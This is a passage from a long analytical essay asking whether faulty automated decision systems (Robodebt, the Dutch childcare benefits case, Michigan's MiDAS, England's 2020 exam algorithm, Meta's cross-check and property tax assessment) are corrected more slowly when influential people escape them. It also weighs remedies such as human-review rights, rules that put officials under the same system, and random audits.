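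American agencies have been moving the other way. According to The Nation, the federal government gave the data company Palantir a no-bid contract around the end of 2025 for an AI system to look for fraud among food-assistance recipients. Earlier, software in Arkansas wrongly cut home care for about 4,000 severely disabled people, and families who asked why were told "the computer did it". A court made the state stop. Illinois and Los Angeles County abandoned their child-welfare software because it made so many mistakes.

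*Austerity Intelligence* (De Liban, 2025) draws on 12 years of legal aid work, mostly in Arkansas. Some clients lost benefits because software failed to recognise valid paperwork, and others because it wrongly linked them to other people's bank accounts. De Liban argues that people who lose a benefit spend weeks on the phone, in food bank queues and pleading with landlords, which leaves them less time for meetings, voting or a lawsuit. A faulty system can therefore reduce complaints, and so the pressure to fix it, even if no influential person ever leaves it. The essay is a call to action, and its claim that human decisions are generally easier to challenge does not fit the Dutch case, in which human officials took years to deal with parents' objections.

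### Absence more than exit

Almost none of these cases involved elite exit, because most influential people were never subject to the automated decisions. If they could have made a difference, the delay in fixing the systems is better explained by their never having faced these decisions than by their opting out.

The three systems reached some people outside the poorest groups. Robodebt went back up to five years, so it pursued former students and former unemployed people, some of whom presumably had good jobs by then. Unemployment insurance in Michigan covers well-paid employees who lose their jobs. Dutch parents with higher incomes got a smaller childcare allowance, so an error cost them less. They were also less likely to reach the sum above which the tax administration looked for malice. A threshold like that works as an exemption for the better-off, even if nobody intended one. A memo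 from February 2016 proposed that officials treat everyone who owed more than €3,000 as malicious, without checking, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests. It is unclear whether anyone acted on it.

Michigan's system covered perhaps the widest range of people and was changed the fastest, as the claim would predict. But the Dutch allowance also went to some better-off families, and the Dutch correction was the slowest. Three cases can't settle the matter, especially when their laws and courts differ so much.

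The Dutch ministers may have missed the problem because it did not affect people they knew. The inquiry concluded that for years they treated each report of hardship as an isolated incident and did not see the scale of the problem. They would probably have noticed a pattern sooner if some of their friends had owed €14,000 over a missing signature. Ignorance does not explain the Australian case, where false debts were widely reported by January 2017 and the scheme ran for nearly three more years.

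In all three cases, some influential people complained on behalf of others. The first warnings came from government lawyers and a judge. In Australia, the law professor Terry Carney, sitting on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled against averaging on 8 March 2017, the first of his five such decisions. The tribunal eventually rejected it in 424 cases, according to a minister's answer in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. If each ruling had a 2% chance of leading to a repair, as in the invented example where complaints sometimes led to one, the chance that none of the 424 would do so is about one in 5,000. The real chance per complaint must have been far lower. A few hundred more appeals from better-connected people would have changed little unless they had gone somewhere other than the tribunal.

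### How officials treated the complaints

There is good evidence that officials and ministers discounted complaints because of who was making them. The royal commission found that Alan Tudge, the Australian minister responsible for the scheme from 2016, had used claimants' information in the media to distract from criticism. It considered this an abuse of power that undermined the credibility of complaints, and thought it worse because many of the people affected depended on his department for their living. Weekly reports by Dutch investigators show that they thought parents were unlikely to be acting in good faith, so they still saw a parent who produced a missing receipt as a fraudster.

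Michigan's agency may have been more lenient with employers than with claimants. In January 2017 state auditors found that it still hadn't fully complied with calls to be more aggressive in pursuing employers who owed it money, and that it had filed claims against property in counties where the employer owned none, according to the Associated Press (2017). These failures helped employers, who were better able to complain than claimants. Incompetence could also explain them, since the agency made errors in pursuing claimants too.

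Australian officials also kept strong cases quiet. When the tribunal ruled against a debt, the department could have appealed to a higher level, whose decisions were public, or changed its method. Instead, it corrected that person's debt and kept using the method. First-level rulings were unpublished, so the government avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if people had learned how many it had lost, according to royal commission findings reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Some of this was neglect. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the commission she had not read the key 2017 ruling, and that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

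The government treated court cases similarly. A speech to parliament reproduced in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice* counts 76 other occasions on which the government cut a debt to zero after someone went to court. The speaker belonged to the party that had set up the royal commission and had strong reason to emphasize the number, but Masterton's case is well documented. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a former official maintained at the commission's hearings that the department had believed averaging was valid. The commissioner asked why, in that case, it hadn't argued the point in the Federal Court.

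The Dutch tax administration used the courts in the opposite way, seeking rulings on its strict rule because it expected to win. It became cautious about precedents only when it was losing. The inquiry found that fear of what a precedent might cost, rather than the immediate cost, held up compensation for the first few hundred families in 2019. Before that, officials had apologised to parents individually and left each to apply for damages.

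This weakens the idea that influential claimants would have forced a repair. An Australian official facing an angry, well-connected person with a false debt could simply set that debt to zero, as the department was already doing for ordinary people who reached a court. An override cannot end a lawsuit if the person suing also wants something it doesn't provide. Amato's case continued because she wanted interest as well as a refund, and Bauserman's continued for seven years because he wanted damages. Rich claimants might have been better able to press such claims, but they would also have had less need of a few hundred dollars in interest.

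### Other reasons for the delay

Money is the most obvious rival explanation. Robodebt was supposed to provide most of its package's A$1.7 billion in savings. The government had put those savings in its budget before the scheme started, so abandoning the scheme meant finding the money elsewhere. The Dutch tax administration received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup that sum every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits, and it followed that arrangement until 2019. Officials with such a target have a reason to doubt every complaint, regardless of who makes it.

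Legal complexity helps explain the Dutch case, where two ministries shared responsibility and the highest administrative court kept approving the strict rule. It explains very little in Australia, where the law required decisions to be based on actual fortnightly income and nearly every independent lawyer who examined the question agreed.

Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Officials had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now people had to prove that it didn't, with payslips up to five years old. The department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, partly because letters went to old addresses, and the software raised debts against those who didn't. The department left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. A design like this produces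 false debts and suppresses complaints about them.

Finally, politicians in all three places were under pressure to catch cheats. Scott Morrison, Australia's social services minister when the scheme began, had promised to be a "welfare cop on the beat". In the Netherlands, a Bulgarian gang's use of fake addresses to claim benefits caused an outcry in 2013. Michigan's auditors criticised the unemployment office in 2011 for missing overpayments and fraud that cost an estimated $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). Auditors are a usual substitute for elite complaints, but here they pushed the agency to find more fraud.

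These explanations overlap with elite absence. It is easier to set a savings target for a benefit that no minister's family receives, and easier to talk about cheats when few claimants are in the audience. The royal commission thought that a law allowing Robodebt's method would have met opposition in parliament and from the public. Claimants therefore had some potential allies, but the people who wrote the cabinet proposal kept the issue away from those allies.

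### Offices run by people

Human-run welfare offices also leave errors uncorrected. Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing approach before the tax administration had a computer system for checking claims on a large scale. Not having one made things worse, since parents could learn of a mistake five years late. Digitisation and budget cuts later reduced help for people who struggled with forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). In Australia, the earlier manual reviews limited the harm mainly because officers could handle only about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt's planners proposed 866,857 reviews for its first three years of records.

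Michigan is the hardest case for the claim. During the pandemic the agency's managers removed fraud controls from MiDAS, and the state improperly paid out billions of dollars. The agency's staff and the US Department of Labor had pointed out problems, but the agency's leaders repeatedly failed to deal with them properly or in time, according to the state audit described in WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*. This time the errors favoured claimants, and the Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment programmes, is about as influential a complainant as a state agency can have.

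## Comparisons of systems that reached the powerful with systems that spared them

Hardly any influential people faced the welfare systems that took years to correct. That fits the loss-of-pressure claim, but testing the claim requires a comparison. If the claim is right, institutions should correct a faulty system sooner when it also applies to influential people. England's exam-grading algorithm covered them along with everyone else, Meta's moderation software largely exempted them, and American property-tax valuation has always included them.

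### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of Covid-19. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would have got in each subject and to rank the pupils taking it. The teachers' grades were generous overall, so Ofqual instead used a statistical model for most A-levels, the exams that decide many university places.

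The model took the distribution of a school's grades in a subject over the previous three years, adjusted it for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order. Suppose 20 pupils were taking maths and the adjusted distribution was 10% A*, 20% A, 30% B and 40% C. The top two pupils would get an A*, the next four an A, the next six a B and the last eight a C, whatever grades their teachers had proposed. An outstanding pupil at a school that had never produced an A* was unlikely to get one.

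This method is unreliable for small classes, because one unusual pupil can skew the record. Where a school had about five pupils or fewer in a subject, Ofqual kept the teachers' grades, and for classes of up to about 15 it combined them with the model's. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so more of their pupils kept their teachers' generous grades. In the results published on 13 August, the share of A* and A grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives (ordinary state schools). Nationally, the model lowered nearly 40% of teachers' grades.

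Pupils protested outside the Department for Education, headteachers and opposition politicians objected, and lawyers prepared challenges. Conservative members of parliament, whose constituents were complaining too, pressed their own government. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, ruled out a U-turn, then withdrew the model's grades on 17 August, four days after the results. Exam boards reverted to the teachers' grades for pupils around the world. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, found such reversals unusual, since most organisations that abandon a system never revisit the decisions it has already made.

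The correction took four days, compared with 15 months to ten years for the welfare systems, and no family could pay to avoid the grading. The case therefore fits the claim, but there are other explanations for the speed. Every pupil got their results on the same morning and could soon find out what grades their teachers had proposed. Universities were filling their places that week. Ofqual already held a complete set of replacement grades, and the government was not relying on the algorithm to save money, as Australia's government was with Robodebt.

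Scotland used a similar method that summer, and it hurt the poorest pupils most. Moderation cut their pass rate at Higher, the exam for university entry, by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for the richest pupils. The Scottish government reversed the downgrades in a week. That suggests visibility and timing mattered at least as much as the status of the victims, although many well-off Scottish families were angry too. Warnings from influential people had also achieved little before the harm was visible. In July a House of Commons committee raised concerns that the English model might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils, but Ofqual went ahead.

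The replacement grades were not clearly more accurate either. About 38% of final A-level grades in England were A* or A, up from about 25% in 2019. The protesters got rid of an arbitrary rule, but most of them wanted higher grades rather than grades that were correct on average.

### Meta's list

Meta deliberately spared influential people through its cross-check programme, which keeps listed users' posts up while people review them. The programme dates from 2013, and by October 2021 its lists covered about 660,000 users and organisations, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The fullest account is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022 after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents about the programme. Meta funds the Board but does not run it, and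 can ignore its policy advice.

Everyone else faced a system that made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce Meta's rules. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. Cross-check sent about 0.01% of the content marked for enforcement, or perhaps 10,000 items a day, to reviewers who could apply all the rules, including exceptions for newsworthy posts. A listed user's post always reached those reviewers before Meta removed it.

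Meta decided whom to list partly by how senior an executive would have to step in if it made a mistake. The Board concluded that a key purpose of the list was to avoid provoking people who could reach top executives directly or create a public controversy. This is good evidence for two parts of the loss-of-pressure claim, that Meta expected powerful people to complain effectively and that it exempted them for that reason. Hirschman thought a lazy monopoly might do something similar with its most uncomfortable critics.

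It is much harder to say whether errors against ordinary users lasted longer as a result. Comparing accuracy would be a first step, but Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta relied on the "overturn rate", the share of posts marked for removal that reviewers then decided to keep. For listed users, this ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. The measure assumes that the second decision is the right one, so a reviewer who kept every post would have an overturn rate of 100%, even if some of the posts broke the rules.

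Some mistakes favoured the people on Meta's list. Decisions on their posts took more than five days on average and about 12 days in the United States, and one post waited 222 days. A football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video got 56 million views before Meta took it down. Meta usually disabled accounts for this, but here it only removed the post. Because the star had no reason to complain about such a failure, putting users like this back into the ordinary system would reduce these failures but would not produce complaints about them.

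Meta's list also took reviewers' time away from other users. Since 2021, software has flagged some ordinary users' posts for a second review, but reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first. If no one reviewed an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta reverted to its original decision, usually removal. When reviewers did reach these posts, they overturned the original decision about 80% of the time in February 2022 and 70% of the time that spring. If the unreviewed posts were similar, Meta was wrong about most of them too, though its error rate on them was probably somewhat lower because the software put the most likely mistakes first in the queue.

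### What has changed at Meta

The Board understood the extension of second reviews to ordinary users to be partly a response to criticism of the list, including the criticism that followed Haugen's disclosures. A whistleblower and a newspaper therefore seem to have helped ordinary users get second reviews even though the list existed, which counts against the last step of the claim.

Meta accepted 11 of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and said it would consider one. It refused to let users apply to join the list or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that either change would help people abuse the system. The Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog of listed users' posts and cut a list of exemptions from enforcement by more than half.

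The Board recommended that Meta use its data on accounts it has often penalised by mistake to improve enforcement for everyone, so that it would correct the system as well as individual decisions. Meta accepted this in full, but at the end of 2025 it still classed the recommendation as long-term work. Its plans for 2026 were mainly to get better at identifying groups who might need quick protection during sensitive events, which sounds more like making another list of protected users than fixing enforcement for everyone.

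A more general improvement came in 2025. The cross-check teams asked the Board how they could cover more users, and Meta then invested more in a system that sends a case to several reviewers and takes a majority vote, according to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025). If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 97% of the time. In practice, reviewers read the same guidelines and will often make the same mistake, so the gain is probably smaller.

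Powerful people may also have got Meta to loosen its rules for everybody. In January 2025, just before Donald Trump's second term, Meta cut its fact-checking and eased its limits on what users could say about topics such as immigration and gender identity. American conservatives had complained for years that Meta removed too much. Many were prominent enough to qualify for the list, so the exemption evidently did not stop them complaining. Whether the change was a correction depends on one's view of the old rules. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board thought Meta had acted hastily and urged it to assess the possible harm.

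### Automated bans in 2026

Meta has since automated much more of its moderation. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and that Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, but some employees have warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight. If Meta's figures are right, the change has helped ordinary users.

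Users whom Meta bans by mistake can still find it very hard to reach anyone. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed against the deletion of her accounts. A week later Meta refused and told her she could not appeal again. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, without success until the New York Times intervened. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes both cases and a petition in which more than 60,000 users asked for human review of appeals. Meta replied that its older tools, not its new models, had banned the five accounts the newspaper raised. In June the Oversight Board said it had "due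 process concerns" about account bans (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*).

That autumn the errors reached politicians. The campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts. Meta blamed technical faults. The court ordered the company to treat Lula and his opponent equally or face a fine of about $98,000 a day. Meta then listed 17 measures, including a promise that a human would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. In the United States, Meta's software wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement, during a national day of action. The account was visible again after about 90 minutes.

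The court's order and the two-hour promise covered only the candidates. In this episode, influential victims got a quick override and a new exemption, while Meta kept automating. But the episode is very recent, and Brazil's federal prosecutors have sued Meta over account blocks, which could still lead to a change for ordinary users.

### Property taxes

Even rich American homeowners can't leave the automated system that sets their property tax. A county assessor's office typically uses software to estimate what each house would sell for, based on recent sales of similar houses, and bases the tax bill on that estimate. Owners can appeal an estimate they think is too high. If keeping influential people inside a system were enough to get it corrected, these estimates should be accurate.

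Property tax valuations have serious and persistent faults. Christopher Berry, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, found in *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021) that the cheapest tenth of homes in an area typically pay more than twice the effective tax rate of the most expensive tenth. In *The Assessment Gap*, the economists Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied 118 million homes and found that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10 to 13% more tax than other people for the same public services. Part of this gap arises because valuations respond less than market prices do to differences between neighbourhoods. The rest comes from racial differences in appeals and their results, which leave minority owners worse off. Avenancio-León and Howard calculate that adjusting valuations with price indexes for small areas, a change that decades of appeals had not brought about,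 would reduce the inequality by at least 55 to 70%.

Appeals are a poor way to get such a repair because a successful one normally changes the value of only one property, and it can raise other people's taxes. For example, an invented town needs to raise $560,000 from 90 houses worth $200,000 each and ten worth $1 million each. The total value is $28 million, so the tax rate is 2%, and the owner of a cheaper house pays $4,000. If the ten richest owners all appeal and get their valuations cut by 10%, the total falls to $27 million, the rate rises to about 2.07%, and the owner of a cheaper house pays about $4,148.

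Property-tax assessment in Cook County, which includes Chicago, shows that powerful people may have little desire to fix a flawed system. Two of the most powerful politicians in Illinois, the speaker of the state's House of Representatives and a long-serving Chicago alderman, had law firms that handled property-tax appeals. In 2017, a Chicago Tribune investigation showed that the county overvalued cheaper homes and undervalued expensive ones. The assessor lost the Democratic primary the next year, and his successor changed the valuation models and published their code. These changes came about through the work of journalists, researchers and voters, while the appeals had mostly made assessments less fair.

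Property valuation counts against the claim that elite exit removes pressure to fix automated decisions, but it doesn't refute it. The main fault in property valuation favours owners of expensive houses, so they have no reason to object. The claim is more plausible for faults that hurt rich and poor alike, as the exam algorithm's faults did for most pupils.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

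Johnson and colleagues studied a larger set of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. They searched research articles, three databases of AI incidents and the web, talked to experts, and made an extra effort to find cases outside the United States and Europe. They chose the 40 to cover a range of uses, and each had enough public documents to build a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, at least in some places, and were still using the other 16.

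The difference most relevant to elite exit is between consumer products and systems that governments or companies use to judge people who may not know the systems exist. Organisations abandoned the consumer products faster. Activists posted examples of harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by an American eating-disorders charity. An executive of the charity accused one activist of lying, then withdrew the accusation after an outcry, and the charity dropped the chatbot. By contrast, Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing software for more than a year before residents learned about it.

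Customers are not the same as elites, though, and this pattern would appear even if status made no difference. A customer knows the product exists, can share a screenshot of what it did and can buy from another company. Someone whom software has flagged for a police patrol can do none of these things, whether rich or poor. The study supports the claim that it matters whether people know the system exists, which is slightly different from the claim that influential people must be among its victims.

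Johnson and colleagues also found that organisations were less likely to abandon a system or address criticism of it when they settled a complaint privately. Zoom ignored complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one user's tweet spread widely. The company then invited him to a call, and he said afterwards that he was satisfied the company was serious. Nobody else learned what it had promised. This casts doubt on the idea that influential complainers help everyone, because they are the most likely to get a private call.

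Whether a system was corrected or dropped also depended on factors unrelated to who complained. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than software that other procedures depended on. News coverage often helped. Oregon's child-welfare agency stopped using a risk model two weeks after an Associated Press story, following a four-year pilot and a call from a US senator. Lawsuits also worked but took years. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's home-care algorithm worked 2,000 hours and spent over $40,000 on experts. Their clients were on Medicaid, so this is another correction that people with little money got through lawyers.

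The study can suggest causes but can't measure them. Johnson and colleagues read and sorted public documents, so they could not see private reasons for dropping a system, such as pressure from shareholders. They searched in English, and most of the cases they found were American. They also did not count repaired systems as abandoned, although repair is often the better result and is the main concern of the loss-of-pressure claim.

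The study's main limitation is how it selected its 40 systems, each of which had already drawn enough criticism for somebody to call for its end. If elite exit does its damage by leaving too few people complaining about a fault to start a campaign, the study misses the worst examples. The cases in this section have the same limitation, since newspapers do not investigate obscure faults and oversight boards do not issue opinions on them.

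### A fairer comparison

The English exams, Meta and the property assessors differ in too many ways to show how much influential victims help get a system corrected. The exam algorithm's results all came out on one day and a replacement was ready, while a wrong property valuation arrives as one line in a tax bill. Medicare's WISeR programme also reached an influential group but, unlike the exam algorithm, was still running eleven months later. Even if influence made no difference, the system that judged the most influential people would be corrected fastest by chance in a third of such three-way comparisons.

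A better test would compare many faults inside one institution, so that the law, management and budget were the same. Researchers should pair each fault that affected influential users with one that affected only ordinary users and was similar in how many people it harmed, how easily they could notice it, how much it would cost to repair, and whether the institution gained money from it. They should measure the time to repair from when anyone first recorded the fault, not from when newspapers reported it, and count overrides separately from repairs.

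When Meta cut its exemptions by more than half, some rules presumably began to apply to influential users who had been exempt from them. Researchers could check whether Meta then repaired those rules faster than rules whose exemptions it had kept, and Meta probably has the records for this comparison. If Meta repaired 40% of the faults in one group within a year and 30% in the other, a simple comparison would need about 350 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to know why Meta ended each exemption. If it did so only for rules that it already planned to improve, faster repairs would not show that applying the rules to influential users had caused them.

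## Evidence on remedies that would restore the pressure

Lawmakers and judges have acted without a clean test of the loss-of-pressure claim. Some have given everyone a right to a human decision, and others have tried to make officials use the services they run. Many countries rely on audits and lawsuits that work regardless of who the victims are. Few of these measures were meant to speed up systemic correction, so their results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

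### A human decision for everyone

Lévesque considers letting everyone, not only powerful people, have a human decide their case the most direct way to reduce analog privilege, and points to EU law as a sign that it is feasible. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly serious. An organisation can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly agrees. If it relies on a contract or on agreement, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

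Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Helbing explains in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the article stops applying once somebody with the power to change the software's result actually reviews it. The person affected then loses the right to ask for human review. That is reasonable if the reviewer considered the application properly, but a rejected applicant can't see whether anyone read it or just approved the whole list. The EU's highest court closed part of this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

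In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in hiring and credit. National governments resisted the change. An early compromise draft left it out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and a later one restated the right in its preamble, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The existing wording still applies. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

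The EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for an explanation of a harmful decision based on a high-risk AI system. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the person affected can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and the main elements of the decision. This right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. It is hard to see which systems the right covers during those 16 months. An explanation also does not by itself reverse a decision, though it may help someone write a better complaint.

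Americans' rights over automated decisions depend on the state. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The law covers software that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person sign off. After an unfavorable decision, people will get an explanation, a chance to correct their data and a meaningful human review.

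In exchange, Colorado gave up most of the old law's requirements for companies to assess their systems' effects in advance, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Those assessments could have uncovered an error that affected everybody. The new rights begin with one person who has already lost out and noticed, so in effect they allow individual decisions to be overridden without correcting the system.

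### Who uses these rights, and what reviewers catch

A right to have a human involved in a decision does little for people who don't know about it. In *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), an EU-wide survey, 41% of people had heard of the right to have a say when decisions are automated, compared with 65% for the right to see their own data. The rights people had used most were objecting to direct marketing (24%), seeing their data (18%) and correcting it (16%). The right concerning automated decisions was not among these three, so at most 16% had used it, and the true figure is probably far lower.

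People use a right to review much more when they can do so by clicking a button on a screen. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to offer free internal appeals against moderation decisions and bars them from deciding those appeals by software alone. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had appealed against 165 million decisions and platforms had reversed 30% of them. These counts don't separate rich users from poor ones, but there are too many appeals for them all to have come from an elite.

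If platforms fixed their software when appeals revealed mistakes, the share of successful appeals should fall over time. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39%. This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, and a few very large companies dominate the totals, but the two figures show no sign of a fall.

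A human reviewer may also miss errors. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the people were better than the AI at a task, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

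An appeal can work better than this if the person appealing supplies new information, such as the missing documents that won some Medicare Advantage appeals. The reviewer's training and independence also seem to matter. Doctors reviewing WISeR decisions in Texas reversed more than half of the initial refusals, while Michigan's unemployment staff went along with many false accusations of fraud. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users attach explanations or evidence to their appeals, which would leave a reviewer with little information beyond what the software had. Platforms that fail to fix such problems risk fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

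### Whether a universal opt-out would drain complaints

A right to ask for a human at the start lets people leave the automated system without paying, so it could cause the same problem as elite exit. In the invented complaint table, influential users made up a tenth of the 10,000 users and filed nearly half of the complaints. If half of them opted out, along with 5% of everyone else, the system would lose only 9.5% of its users, but complaints would fall by 26%, from 42.5 to about 31. Complaints would fall in proportion to users only if both groups opted out at the same rate, which is unlikely when so many people have never heard of the right.

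People who opt out cost the institution money, unlike those who pay for a private alternative. If each human decision costs £30, the 950 people who opted out cost £28,500 a year, slightly more than the £25,000 repair in the earlier example. That gives the institution a reason to repair the software and win them back. But the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues casts some doubt on whether a repair would win them back, since job seekers wanted a human about as much when the software made few errors as when it made many. If people kept opting out after the repair, the institution would not save the money.

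Unlike an opt-out, a right to review after the decision can expose the software's errors, because a reviewer who reverses one can record why. California's privacy regulator finalised rules in 2025 that let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans from January 2027. A business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. This exception may be better for the people who stay in the automated system, though privacy campaigners may see it as a loophole. The benefit depends on the business studying its reversals, which few laws require.

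### Putting officials under the same system

Another approach is to stop powerful people from leaving. The best-known American attempt is a clause in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The clause began as a proposal by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, who wanted lawmakers to live with what they were making for everyone else. From 2014, the government could offer members of Congress and their office staff only health plans created under the law or sold on its exchanges, the public marketplaces for insurance.

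Congress soon softened the effect. Members and staff stood to lose their employer's contribution to their premiums, which for many was worth thousands of dollars a year. In 2013 the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employees' benefits, decided that the government could keep contributing if they bought plans through the small-business section of Washington, D.C.'s exchange, although that section served employers with up to 50 staff and Congress has thousands. Members could also decide which of their aides counted as office staff, and some kept leadership aides on the old federal plans. Members can still use Congress's own doctors for an annual fee, and they can get treatment at military hospitals.

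No known study has measured whether the clause improved the exchanges. It does not seem to have made members protective of the law, since the House voted in 2017 to repeal much of the law while its members were still subject to the clause. Nearly all members were also on one city's exchange, so complaining about its website would not have helped a customer in Texas.

In 2023, hackers stole the personal details of about 56,000 of the D.C. exchange's customers, including members of Congress. The leaders of both parties in the House wrote to the exchange's director within days, and two subcommittees held a hearing the next month. Most thefts of that size receive far less attention. But the exchange had already shut down the misconfigured server responsible, so the attention didn't cause that repair, though it may have made later security work more thorough.

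In August 2015 the Allahabad High Court ordered Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, to make government employees, elected representatives, judges and others paid from public funds send their children to its public primary schools. Justice Sudhir Agarwal, who was hearing a dispute over teacher recruitment, blamed the schools' poor condition partly on officials not sending their own children there, which is close to Hirschman's argument. Under the order, anyone who chose a private school would have to pay the government the equivalent of its fees, and could lose pay rises and promotions for a time.

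The state did not carry out the order, so there is no effect to measure. Soon afterwards, the state dismissed Shiv Kumar Pathak, a teacher who had brought the case. The officials responsible for enforcing the order were among those it would have hurt, and the court had no practical way to make them comply. A legislature that wanted to put its own members under a faulty automated system would face the same difficulty.

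Enforcement might not have helped most schools. Senior officials live mainly in cities, and a district magistrate could have had a better maths teacher transferred to their own child's school. The equivalent in software is a mark on an official's file that sends it to a careful reviewer.

Lévesque gives a more basic reason for caution, with child-welfare software as the example. An agency could add records from private therapists and expensive rehabilitation clinics, so that the training data included wealthy families and the software monitored rich parents as closely as poor ones. But if the software wrongly casts suspicion on families, it would now harm more of them. Lévesque thinks wider coverage is worthwhile only if agencies also change how they use the predictions, for example by offering struggling families support instead of investigating them.

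The complaint table gives a rough idea of when the extra harm would be worth it. Without the 1,000 influential users, the system makes 450 errors a year and receives 22.5 complaints. If each complaint has a 2% chance of leading to a repair, the average wait for one is

1 / (22.5 × 0.02) ≈ 2.2 years

and the system makes about 1,000 errors in that time. Bringing the influential users in raises the errors to 500 a year and the complaints to 42.5, so the average wait falls to about 1.2 years and the total to about 590 errors. The influential users suffer about 59 of these, and everybody else suffers about 530 instead of 1,000.

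If the institution overrides individual errors but never learns from them, the people already in the system gain nothing, and the newcomers suffer 50 errors a year, 30 of which nobody corrects. Compulsory inclusion therefore makes sense only for institutions that already learn from complaints, and the welfare agencies in the case histories mostly did not.

### Finding errors without complaints

Errors can also come to light without complaints if an institution has to look for them. The simplest method is to check a random sample of decisions. If an auditor re-examined 400 randomly chosen Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody had appealed and found a quarter to be wrong, the true share would probably be within about four percentage points of that. The same method would work for Universal Credit sanctions or rejected job applicants.

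Random checks have led to at least one systemic correction in a case with no powerful victims. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers to learn how people underpay. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) combined those results with ordinary audit records and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Much of the gap came from audits over the Earned Income Tax Credit. It did not seem to reflect more cheating by Black claimants, and the random audits showed that software designed to find the most unpaid tax would have chosen different people.

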